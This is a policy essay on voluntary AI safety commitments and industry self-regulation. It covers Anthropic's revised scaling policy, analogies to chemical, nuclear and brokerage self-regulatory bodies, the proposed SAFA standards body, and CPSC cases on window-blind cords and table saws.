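Most of the promises so far covered things that companies already did or could easily do. A promise to stop training is much harder to keep, because a lab that stops loses ground to its rivals. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained such a promise, but in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

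The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, and a roadmap of safety goals that outsiders could use to judge it.

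Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Another reason was that test results were often ambiguous, when the company had expected clear signs that a model had crossed a threshold. It also concluded that a single company could not meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments, which were slow to act.

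Critics answer that racing between rivals is the reason a promise to pause is needed. Under the new conditions, Anthropic judges for itself whether it is ahead, and in a close race a lab can nearly always say that it is not. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, found the change understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

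Gan's model of three racing labs supports Anthropic's argument that waiting puts a lab at a disadvantage, mostly because the labs are competing for a commercial prize. But that competition was already under way in 2023, when Anthropic made its promise and gained a reputation for caution by doing so. The problem with testing is a better reason for a change, because Anthropic could only have discovered it by trying, though it is a stronger reason for setting new thresholds than for removing the pause.

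The Seoul commitment not to develop a model with intolerable risks has no exception for a lab that is behind its competitors. Anthropic can argue that it still complies, because the signers decide for themselves which risks are intolerable. Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down together, which the accord he signed does not require.

### Vague, unkept and rewritten promises

When people say that voluntary commitments have failed, they may mean quite different things, and each needs its own remedy.

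Outsiders cannot prove that a company has broken a vague promise. Examples of vague wording include "protecting children," from a 2023 promise, and xAI's "may utilize." The remedy is to state the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it, as Wang and colleagues recommend. They also recommend tailoring promises to each company, because a company that trains no models has no model weights to protect.

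Some companies break promises that are clear. The plainest case is the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul but did not publish. Better wording would not have helped, because anyone can tell whether a document exists. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signer publish a report within, say, six months on what it did for every commitment. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its actions to its promises, and the researchers recommend that other companies do the same. Anthropic writes the page itself, though, and they caution that it does not prove compliance. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding people who report flaws, but did not specify that its reward scheme covered its AI systems.

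A company that rewrites a promise can still truthfully say that it follows its current policy. Anthropic changed its policy, and in February 2025 Google removed a ban on AI for weapons that had been in its principles for nearly seven years. Companies do need to revise mistaken policies, and a safety library would need to revise its entries too. A fair procedure would give notice of any weakening, show the old and new texts side by side, and keep the old rule in force for models already in training, so that a company could not escape a rule during an expensive training run by calling it mistaken.

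Companies also cannot rewrite an outside standard that they adopt. Anthropic can amend its Responsible Scaling Policy whenever it likes, but it would lose its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if it stopped meeting that standard. However, ISO/IEC 42001 contains nothing as demanding as a promise to pause.

### The case for voluntary pledges

Defenders of voluntary standards can point to practices that hardly existed before companies promised them. No major developer had a safety framework in the summer of 2023. Three had one when the Seoul summit opened, and 12 did by the end of 2025. Four companies kept one of their promises to the White House by founding the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing.

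Voluntary schemes also let companies try different methods before anyone knows which works best, and can cover several countries without waiting for their parliaments to agree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these advantages and note that binding AI rules were too new in 2025 for anyone to show that they worked better than voluntary schemes. Some promises later became law, starting with the duty to publish a safety framework, and lawmakers could copy what companies had already tried.

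The companies might have done some of this anyway. Anthropic and METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a safety framework without a government asking for one. The Seoul summit probably deserves more credit for spreading the idea, since nine of the 12 frameworks came afterwards, including some from companies that had shown little interest before. But those nine include the thinnest frameworks, so pressure to publish seems to have done more to increase the number of frameworks than to make them strict.

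Published promises also let outsiders notice when a company drops them, though the company may not have intended this. Because the earlier text was public, outsiders noticed that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. A developer that never made such a promise could keep training in the same circumstances, and critics would have no published commitment to cite against it.

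## Inspection and penalties in industry-run schemes

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, critics could object, but nobody could fine the company or stop it from training models. Some industries have set up self-regulatory bodies, which they fund and largely run, to set rules for their members and sometimes inspect or punish them. Three American schemes differ widely in how far they inspect and punish members: the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, the nuclear operators' institute INPO, and FINRA, which polices stockbrokers.

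| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Members of the main chemical trade association | Every operator of a commercial nuclear plant | Every firm that trades securities for the public |
| Who inspects | Each company assessed itself | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | FINRA's own examiners |
| What happens to a laggard | Pressure from other members, and rarely anything more | A bad grade that other chief executives see, and dearer insurance | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business |
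| Public authority behind the scheme | None, although regulators enforced pollution law separately | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant | The Securities and Exchange Commission approves rules and can overturn penalties |

### Responsible Care and the firms it attracted

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies in other countries expected public hostility and stricter laws. Canadian companies started the Responsible Care programme the next year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. The programme's codes covered subjects such as pollution, plant accidents, the transport of chemicals and relations with neighbours.

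Each company judged its own progress and reported it to the association, which kept the results to itself. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it does not seem to have used that power in the programme's first decade.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme's members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a government register in which American plants must report how much of each listed chemical they release, and weighted the chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each plant's releases with an estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. Their data ran from 1987 to 1996, which covered years before and after the programme began.

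The companies that joined tended to be dirtier, larger and better known than others in the same branch of the industry. Both groups became cleaner over the period, but members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

Members and non-members were different kinds of company, so the comparison might be unfair to the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to solve this problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used regulatory pressure on companies to isolate the programme's effect, because it pushed companies to join and, they assumed, did not otherwise affect what a particular plant released. By their estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants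 in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the members were roughly four years behind. The estimate is only as good as the assumption about regulatory pressure, but it points in the same direction as the earlier study.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69 percent. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own workers and makes the news, while slow pollution mostly harms other people, who may never trace it to a source. If so, an AI scheme without penalties would work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model, and less well against harms to outsiders that are hard to trace.

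A scheme without sanctions can attract firms that want to deflect public criticism. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the programme's logo is worth 5 units to a heavy polluter under public suspicion, but only 1 to a clean company that its neighbours already trust. Dues and paperwork cost each of them 2. If nobody inspects, the polluter gains 3 by joining and the clean company loses 1, so the polluters join and the public learns very little from the logo.

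If inspectors make every member follow the codes, and cleaning up would cost the polluter another 6 units, joining for the logo alone would leave it 3 units worse off. Once the polluters have stayed out or cleaned up, the logo shows that a member is clean, and it may become valuable enough for clean companies to pay for it.

The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, changed the rules in 2005. Members could previously vouch for themselves, but now they must hire outside auditors to certify their management systems every three years. A company that isn't certified risks losing its membership. The council also publishes some figures on individual companies.

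Both pollution studies used data from before this change, so they cannot show how much it helped. Its effect may be limited because the certificate, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in AI, covers how a company manages its risks and not the results. A company can therefore pass with emissions well above its neighbours', and it also chooses and pays its auditor.

### INPO and the closed meeting of chief executives

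On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent the accident. A presidential commission criticised both the operator and the government's regulator, and urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

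About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. Many of its members are engineers and managers on loan from other operators. They watch crews in the control room, follow maintenance jobs and ask why people do things the way they do. Someone who runs a reactor for a living can spot a sloppy shift handover that an official reading the paperwork would miss. The visitors also take good ideas back to their own companies, so the inspections help spread them, as a shared library would.

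INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how executives with bad grades had to face peers who believed that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against every operator.

A bad grade also costs money. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators to carry insurance to cover cleanup after an accident. Operators are not legally required to join INPO, but one that left could lose its insurance and then have trouble keeping its licence. The insurance is more useful as pressure on operators than as protection against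 a catastrophe. According to Thomas, private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner.

INPO's inspectors recognised the management problem at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania before the NRC did, but the plant's owner acted on their criticism only after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, and ordered the plant to shut. Early in 1988 INPO told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. The plant did not restart until 1989.

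Industry and government inspectors sometimes both miss a danger. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years when workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output around 1980 and have produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and changes in electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep their plants running.

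Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in some of the ways that made INPO work. There are few companies, they understand one another's technology, and an accident at one could hurt them all. But most nuclear operators were local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost no customers by letting another utility's engineers walk around the control room. OpenAI would risk much more by giving Google's engineers the same access. And no US regulator yet has a power over AI labs comparable to the NRC's power to close a plant.

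### FINRA and compulsory membership

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has the most legal power of the three. It is formally a private non-profit company registered in Delaware, but it has the equivalent of a government agency's judges (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Federal law requires brokerage firms to join it before they can trade securities for the public. Thomas counts more than 3,000 member firms and puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, nearly as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. Fees on the industry fund the budget.

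Suppose a broker keeps buying and selling shares in a retired client's account just to earn commissions. FINRA can examine the firm's records, fine the broker, make him repay the client, and suspend him or bar him for life. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. If the bar stands, he cannot move to another brokerage, because every other brokerage is also a FINRA member.

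FINRA writes its rules subject to the SEC's approval. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision goes through public comment first and often takes a few months. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that 12 of the board's governors represent the public and 10 represent the industry, to limit the industry's influence.

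In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted exchanges to lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review decisions, change rules and enforce the law itself.

Scandals brought further changes. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on Nasdaq hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at their customers' expense. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police them. The SEC then required more diverse boards, with seats for the public. FINRA later created an office for whistleblowers because it had missed Bernie Madoff's fraud.

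Some of FINRA's critics consider it too soft. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules. In 2015 FINRA's fines totalled $95.1 million in an industry of nearly 4,000 firms, or about $24,000 per firm.

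FINRA can also label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" to warn investors, but it labelled no firms in the first year it had this power. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, used public records to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private body. A writer quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) called such organisations an "administrative state inside the administrative state". At least one federal appeals court has shown some sympathy with this view. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, which would have put the firm out of business. The court held at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

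Both complaints can be true, because a fine that a big bank hardly notices may ruin a small brokerage, and expulsion is so severe that a regulator will hesitate to use it on a firm with millions of customers. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, by Thomas's estimate, and several would be among the largest companies in the world. It would need penalties between a small fine and a ban, such as extra tests, closer monitoring or a delay to one model.

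Congress cannot give a private group coercive power without supervision, so a government agency has to keep the final say. The Cato Institute warns that each extra approval and appeal takes away some of the speed that made self-regulation attractive. It would prefer several specialised private evaluators, each overseen by an agency that knows the subject, with sanctions left to the government. One evaluator might cover cyberattacks and another biological weapons. This would keep any single body from becoming too powerful, but a lab might then seek out the most lenient evaluator.

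### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

In April 2026 Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed that Congress create an AI supervisor and have it recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's self-regulatory body. Google published a similar plan in June. The idea attracted wide attention on 14 July, when Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA.

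Hassabis wanted the industry to provide most of the money, since the body would have to hire excellent engineers and pay for computing. Labs would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in fields such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. It would at first develop its tests in consultation with the labs, and later write its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

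Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority on the board and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a stricter system, with a federal agency like the FAA that could block a model from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said the plan lacked a clear way to move from voluntary to compulsory testing, Kahn reports.

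Within days the Trump administration was reportedly considering a body of this kind under the SEC. It remained unclear what the body would test and how it would be funded, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). After a draft executive order stalled, the companies went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

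Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed more of the plan. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, and the founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The fullest summary is by Li (李), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the news site Wallstreetcn. SAFA would have four main tasks:

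- **Testing before release.** It would support outside tests of new models.
- **Incident reports.** It would specify how developers report safety and security incidents.
- **Auditors.** It would decide which people and organisations are qualified to audit a lab.
- **Earlier promises.** It would spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made.

The last task could help a lot because so many of those commitments are vague. Common incident reports and qualified auditors would also give a shared safety library better evidence than each lab's own account of its safeguards.

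The working group had not agreed on who could join SAFA, or on whether SAFA should run tests itself or leave them to others. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. Li reports that SAFA would define which models need evaluation, and that the group did not expect the first round to cover Meta and many open-source developers. Stan adds that the reports did not set out any enforcement powers.

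The group was also discussing names for the top jobs, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached some of these people. SAFA had not publicly launched by early December.

Li reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical and said companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worries by creating another organisation. The suspicion is reasonable because the three companies behind SAFA also helped found the Forum, which already works on safety standards. SAFA would justify its existence if it inspected labs and published the results, which the Forum does not do.

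### What SAFA would lack without a statute

SAFA's founders can copy FINRA's committees and rulebook, but most of FINRA's power comes from federal law.

| Working part | FINRA | SAFA without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires it | A lab can stay out or leave |
| Rules | Binding once the SEC allows them | Binding only on labs that have agreed by contract |
| Inspection | Members must open their records | Inspectors see what the contract allows |
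| Heaviest penalty | Exclusion from the business | Exclusion from SAFA |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | To whatever panel SAFA creates, or by an ordinary lawsuit |
| Income | Fees that members cannot refuse | Dues that stop when a member leaves |
| Competition law | Congress has approved the structure | No special protection |

Suppose a member's new model fails a test for biological weapons a week before its launch. If SAFA had FINRA's powers, it could order the lab to wait, and a federal agency could enforce the order. As a private club, SAFA could remind the lab of its contract and perhaps collect a fine the lab had agreed to in advance. If the launch was worth billions, the lab could pay the fine or resign from SAFA, then release the model anyway.

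A contract is still better than the unsigned promises of the past. It could require a lab to give six months' notice before leaving, keep records for inspectors and let SAFA announce a failed test. The announcement might harm a lab more than the fine, especially now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. But the three founders would be writing the contract for themselves, so they have little reason to make its terms harsh.

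Access is another weak point. Three policy experts write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that labs now grant outsiders access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under secrecy agreements. They also compare industry funding to the credit ratings that banks bought for their own products before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the people who define "safe". SAFA's founders could adopt this rule without waiting for Congress, but they would have to find someone else to fund the standards.

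INPO's example suggests that outsiders can supply some of the enforcement power an industry-run scheme lacks. Insurers could charge a lab more if it fails SAFA's tests, and business customers could refuse to buy from it. But insurers need accident records to set sensible premiums, and AI has few. Thomas notes that even cybersecurity insurers took decades to reduce their customers' risks, mostly by insisting on basic precautions such as prompt software updates. Labs would also have to be careful about organising the pressure themselves, since an agreement among rivals to cut off a competitor could break antitrust law.

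SAFA would start out stronger than Responsible Care did in the 1990s if outsiders actually tested the models, but it would lack the NRC's power to close a plant and the SEC's power to enforce penalties. The three older schemes suggest that members would probably fix embarrassing and dangerous faults that also threatened their business, but they give much less reason to expect that SAFA could stop a profitable release.

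### Would the rules shut out smaller developers?

Regulation can protect the companies it is meant to control if only they can afford to comply. In a Roosevelt Institute essay on financial crises, Steele (2026) writes that policymakers have to avoid locking in a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. The Straits Times reports that in September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

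The cost of testing could matter to some firms. If a full round of tests cost $10 million, it would add 1 percent for a lab that spent $1 billion on a model. A small company that adapted a free model for $2 million would spend five times as much on the tests as on the adaptation.

Hassabis wants labs to help repair serious weaknesses found after release. This poses a further problem for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Google, by contrast, can change a filter on its own servers overnight. If SAFA required safeguards that work only on a company's own servers, open-weight developers could not comply, however much they spent.

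Supporters answer that the rules would not apply to small companies. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. Thomas would initially set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, which only a handful of models on the market exceed. Developers at that level already spend billions of dollars on computing, so Thomas thinks the cost of compliance would not keep competitors out. He suggests a public register for open-weight models. The government would pay for the first tests, and a company that offered a registered model to customers would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards.

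This is a good answer on cost, at least for now, but it will weaken if training gets cheaper. Hassabis would define the frontier by performance, so the rules could cover an efficient newcomer that lacks an established lab's budget. Fees proportional to computing or revenue would help, as would free tests for a company's first frontier model.

The answer is less convincing on who makes the rules. Thomas himself points out that the membership threshold decides who pays and who votes, so established companies have an interest in where it is set. He would therefore let the government supervisor set it. He would also make foreign developers follow the rules without giving them a vote, partly because their staff could not get clearance for secret tests. That reason is practical, but the arrangement would leave Cohere in much the position Gomez complains about.

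Meta's attitude also suggests that the argument is about more than money. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against a standards body. Meta could easily pay for the tests, but it would have more reason to worry if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had designed them around their own products.

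SAFA has no government supervisor to set the threshold or reject an unfair rule, so its founders would have to limit their own influence. They could give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does, and let outside developers challenge a test before it takes effect. They could also publish the evidence for each requirement and the cost of meeting it, so that a smaller rival could show when a rule was expensive but prevented little harm.

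## When voluntary standards take the place of law

A standards body run by the leading labs could shut out smaller rivals. It could also forestall a law by convincing voters and politicians that the risks of AI are under control. The public can still benefit, because a voluntary measure can arrive sooner than a law and save people years of campaigning. Whether the public does benefit depends mostly on whether the industry does what it promised.

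### How forestalling works

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built an economic model of how an industry can forestall a law. In the model, people campaign for a law only if they expect the gain to exceed the time and money it takes. An industry can therefore prevent a campaign by solving part of the problem first, which reduces what people would gain from a law.

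As an invented example, suppose an AI safety law would be worth 10 units to the public and campaigning for it would cost 6. The public campaigns, wins the law and ends up 4 units better off. Now suppose the labs voluntarily adopt measures worth 5. The law would then add only 5, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public drops the campaign. It keeps the 5 units from the voluntary measures, 1 more than it would have gained by winning the law. The labs also gain, because they provide only half of what the law would have required.

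| What happens | Value to the public | Cost of campaigning | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public campaigns and wins the law | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| The labs promise 5 and deliver it | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The labs promise 5, deliver half, and nobody notices | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| The labs deliver half, and the public notices and wins the law | 10 | 6 | 4 |

A token offer will not stop the public from campaigning for a law if the public can see what it is getting. If the labs offered 3, the law would still add 7, and the public would still spend 6 campaigning for it. The offer has to be worth at least 4, which is what the public would have gained by campaigning. Maxwell and colleagues therefore find conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once they count the cost of political campaigns.

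The third row of the table is the dangerous case, because the public stops campaigning in the expectation of 5 and gets 2.5. If it finds out, the law becomes worth campaigning for again, since it would add 7.5 at a cost of 6. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine Regulation, defends voluntary action on the grounds that disappointed citizens can still campaign with the resources they saved. But they will only do so if they know that they got less than they expected.

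The size of the offer also depends on how easily the public can campaign. If a campaign cost only 3, the labs would have to offer at least 7. If heavy lobbying by the labs raised the cost to 9, an offer of 1 would be enough. Data on toxic chemicals fit this part of the model. Maxwell and colleagues found that a growing threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, led companies to release less of these chemicals. The threat of a law can do some good even if the law never passes, but the benefit may fade once the threat weakens.

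### Where AI differs from the model

The public often cannot tell whether an AI company has kept its promises. Researchers could confirm only about half of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 from public evidence, so the public does not know whether the second or third row of the table applies.

Delay is also more dangerous with AI. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model in the Review of Economic Studies, shows that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. When a river is smelly, the public loses some years of clean water and can then demand a law. But if a lab releases an AI model that helps someone start an epidemic during the delay, a later law cannot undo the deaths.

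The numbers also include a fixed value for the law, though nobody can yet estimate that value with much confidence. A badly written AI law might be worth 2 instead of 10, in which case the public would be better off with almost any voluntary measure. Disagreements about forestalling are often really about how good the law would be.

Finally, the labs act separately, and a single company that moves first can make a law more likely. In 1987 an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, called for a 50 percent cut by 1999 in the production of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The next year DuPont, the largest producer, volunteered to stop making them altogether. According to Lyon, this showed governments that substitutes were affordable, and in 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont benefited because it led its rivals in making the substitutes.

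A lab with unusually good safeguards could have the same motive. If Anthropic can run its classifiers with about 1 percent more computing, a law requiring equally strong protection would burden it little and its weaker rivals much more. A joint pledge by the whole industry doesn't show lawmakers one company going further than the rest, and it may do more to reassure people.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) used experiments to test how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. If people react to voluntary AI programmes in the same way, the White House accord of September 2026 would have reduced demand for strict regulation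 more if Amazon and Microsoft had signed it.

These experiments are good evidence of cause and effect, but they measured what people wanted, not whether a legislature dropped a bill. In other experiments, announcements that companies had changed a practice sometimes had the opposite effect and increased public support for a law requiring it, depending on people's politics.

### A law that prefers voluntary standards

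The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can write binding safety rules for household products, but a 1981 amendment restricts when it may do so. Under the U.S. Code's *Consumer product safety standards*, the agency "shall rely upon" a voluntary standard instead of its own rule if following the standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and manufacturers are likely to follow it on a large scale.

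If the CPSC decides to rely on a voluntary standard while it is writing a rule, it must stop writing the rule. It can rely on a standard only once the standard exists, but under the U.S. Code, a standard exists as soon as the organisation that developed it gives final approval, even if it takes effect later. An industry that expects a rule therefore has a good reason to finish its own standard first.

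The arrangement saves the government money and uses the industry's engineers. But it also requires the CPSC to show that an existing standard is not good enough, and some of the best evidence for that comes from injuries. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended that the CPSC look into taking a more active role in developing these standards, so that weak ones could improve earlier.

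### Window-blind cords

A small child caught in a window blind cord can die silently within minutes. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) counts 209 strangulations and near misses among children aged eight and under from 2009 to 2021. One hundred of the children died, and the agency warns that its count is a minimum.

Manufacturers had long known how to prevent these deaths by removing the cords or putting them out of reach. Their standards committee took more than 20 years to require this, and the 2018 standard required it only for stock blinds, which factories make before anyone orders them. Custom blinds, which made up about 44 percent of units sold and an even larger share of revenue, could still have long cords.

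The manufacturers' association, WCMA, said in 2017 that it would start work on custom blinds within six months of the stock standard taking effect at the end of 2018. It missed that deadline, according to Consumer Federation of America (2022), one of the groups that petitioned the CPSC in 2014 to ban accessible cords.

The CPSC found that custom blinds mostly complied with the voluntary standard, but the standard allowed the dangerous cords, so it failed the law's first condition. Compliance scores for AI companies have the same limitation, because a lab can keep every promise and still be unsafe if it promised too little.

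In November 2022 the agency's commissioners voted 4–0 to require custom blinds to meet the same standard as stock ones from 30 May 2023. They estimated that the rule would cost a household as little as $24 extra each time it replaced all its custom blinds, about once a decade. WCMA sued the same month as the vote.

In September 2023 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because of the agency's mistakes, not because a voluntary standard had legally replaced it. According to a summary of the D.C. Circuit's *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. CPSC* (2023), the agency had violated public comment requirements, misused some data in its cost-benefit analysis, and set an arbitrary deadline. It had also not explained why it believed one company's president over 401 other commenters and its own staff. But the judges rejected the argument that the agency had ignored the industry's revised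 standard, according to Public Citizen's *DC Circuit Vacates CPSC Rule on Window Covering Cords*.

The industry had been drafting that revised standard while the CPSC worked on its rule. The standard took effect on 1 June 2024, a year after the binding rule would have applied. The Window Covering Safety Council's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revised Window Covering Safety Standard* explains that the standard bans free-hanging cords on custom blinds, and cord loops on custom blinds with horizontal slats. Other custom products may still have loops if a device holds them under tension. The public got much of what the rule would have required. The timing suggests the threat of a rule helped, as Maxwell and colleagues would predict.

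Both sides say the history proves them right. WCMA's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* argues that accidents have steadily declined under the voluntary standard, but Courtney Griffin of the Consumer Federation of America (2023) says the voluntary process "has failed children and their families for over two decades".

The CPSC's figures partly support WCMA, since reported deaths fell from 37 in 2014–17 to 22 in 2018–21. However, the recent counts may be incomplete, and the agency warns against reading much into yearly changes. The decline also doesn't rebut Griffin's complaint, which is about how long the fix took. The industry knew how to fix custom blinds when it fixed stock ones, but it took about five more years to change its standard for custom blinds.

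### Table saws

In 2003 the inventors of SawStop asked the CPSC to make table saws safer. Their system detects when a person touches the spinning blade and reacts quickly enough to limit the cut. The industry chose a cheaper approach. Since 2010, its voluntary standard has required better blade guards.

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) reports no detectable fall in injuries after that change, even though a growing share of saws had the new guards. In 2017 American emergency departments treated about 26,500 people for blade injuries, including 2,800 amputations. A study of that year's injuries suggested that the new guards might reduce the risk somewhat, but the benefit was too small to show up in the national figures.

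The CPSC proposed a binding rule for table saws in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The rule would limit the depth of cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe, standing in for a finger, approached the blade at one metre per second. The agency expected the rule to prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, with a net benefit of at least $1.28 billion.

Opponents had serious arguments. SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), a federal office that represents small businesses, warned that the cost would drive most, if not all, small manufacturers out of the market. According to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*, the Federal Trade Commission objected that the rule would force everyone to use one company's patented technology. That company, SawStop, had used its patents to keep a competing Bosch saw out of the country in 2017. But the rule let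 manufacturers choose how to achieve the result it required. By 2023 two of the patents had expired, and another manufacturer was selling a system that pulls the blade away before it touches the hand.

The CPSC, then led by Peter Feldman, withdrew the proposal in September 2025, 22 years after the petition (Federal Register, 2025). CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) defends dropping this and other proposals, arguing that such rules add costs, restrict choice and reduce competition.

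The statement does not mention the blade-guard standard, so it would be wrong to say that the standard defeated the rule, but the standard may have slowed the rule down. The CPSC needed years of injury data to establish that the guards were not working well enough, and by the time it had the data, its leadership had changed.

The saw case shows why compliance alone is a poor measure of success for AI safety standards. A manufacturers' group could have truthfully reported that nearly every new saw complied, while just as many people lost fingers as before. AI labs could likewise report that they all use filters without showing that fewer people get dangerous help. Hospitals counted saw injuries, but nobody keeps comparable figures for AI.

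### The standards body that stalled in 2026

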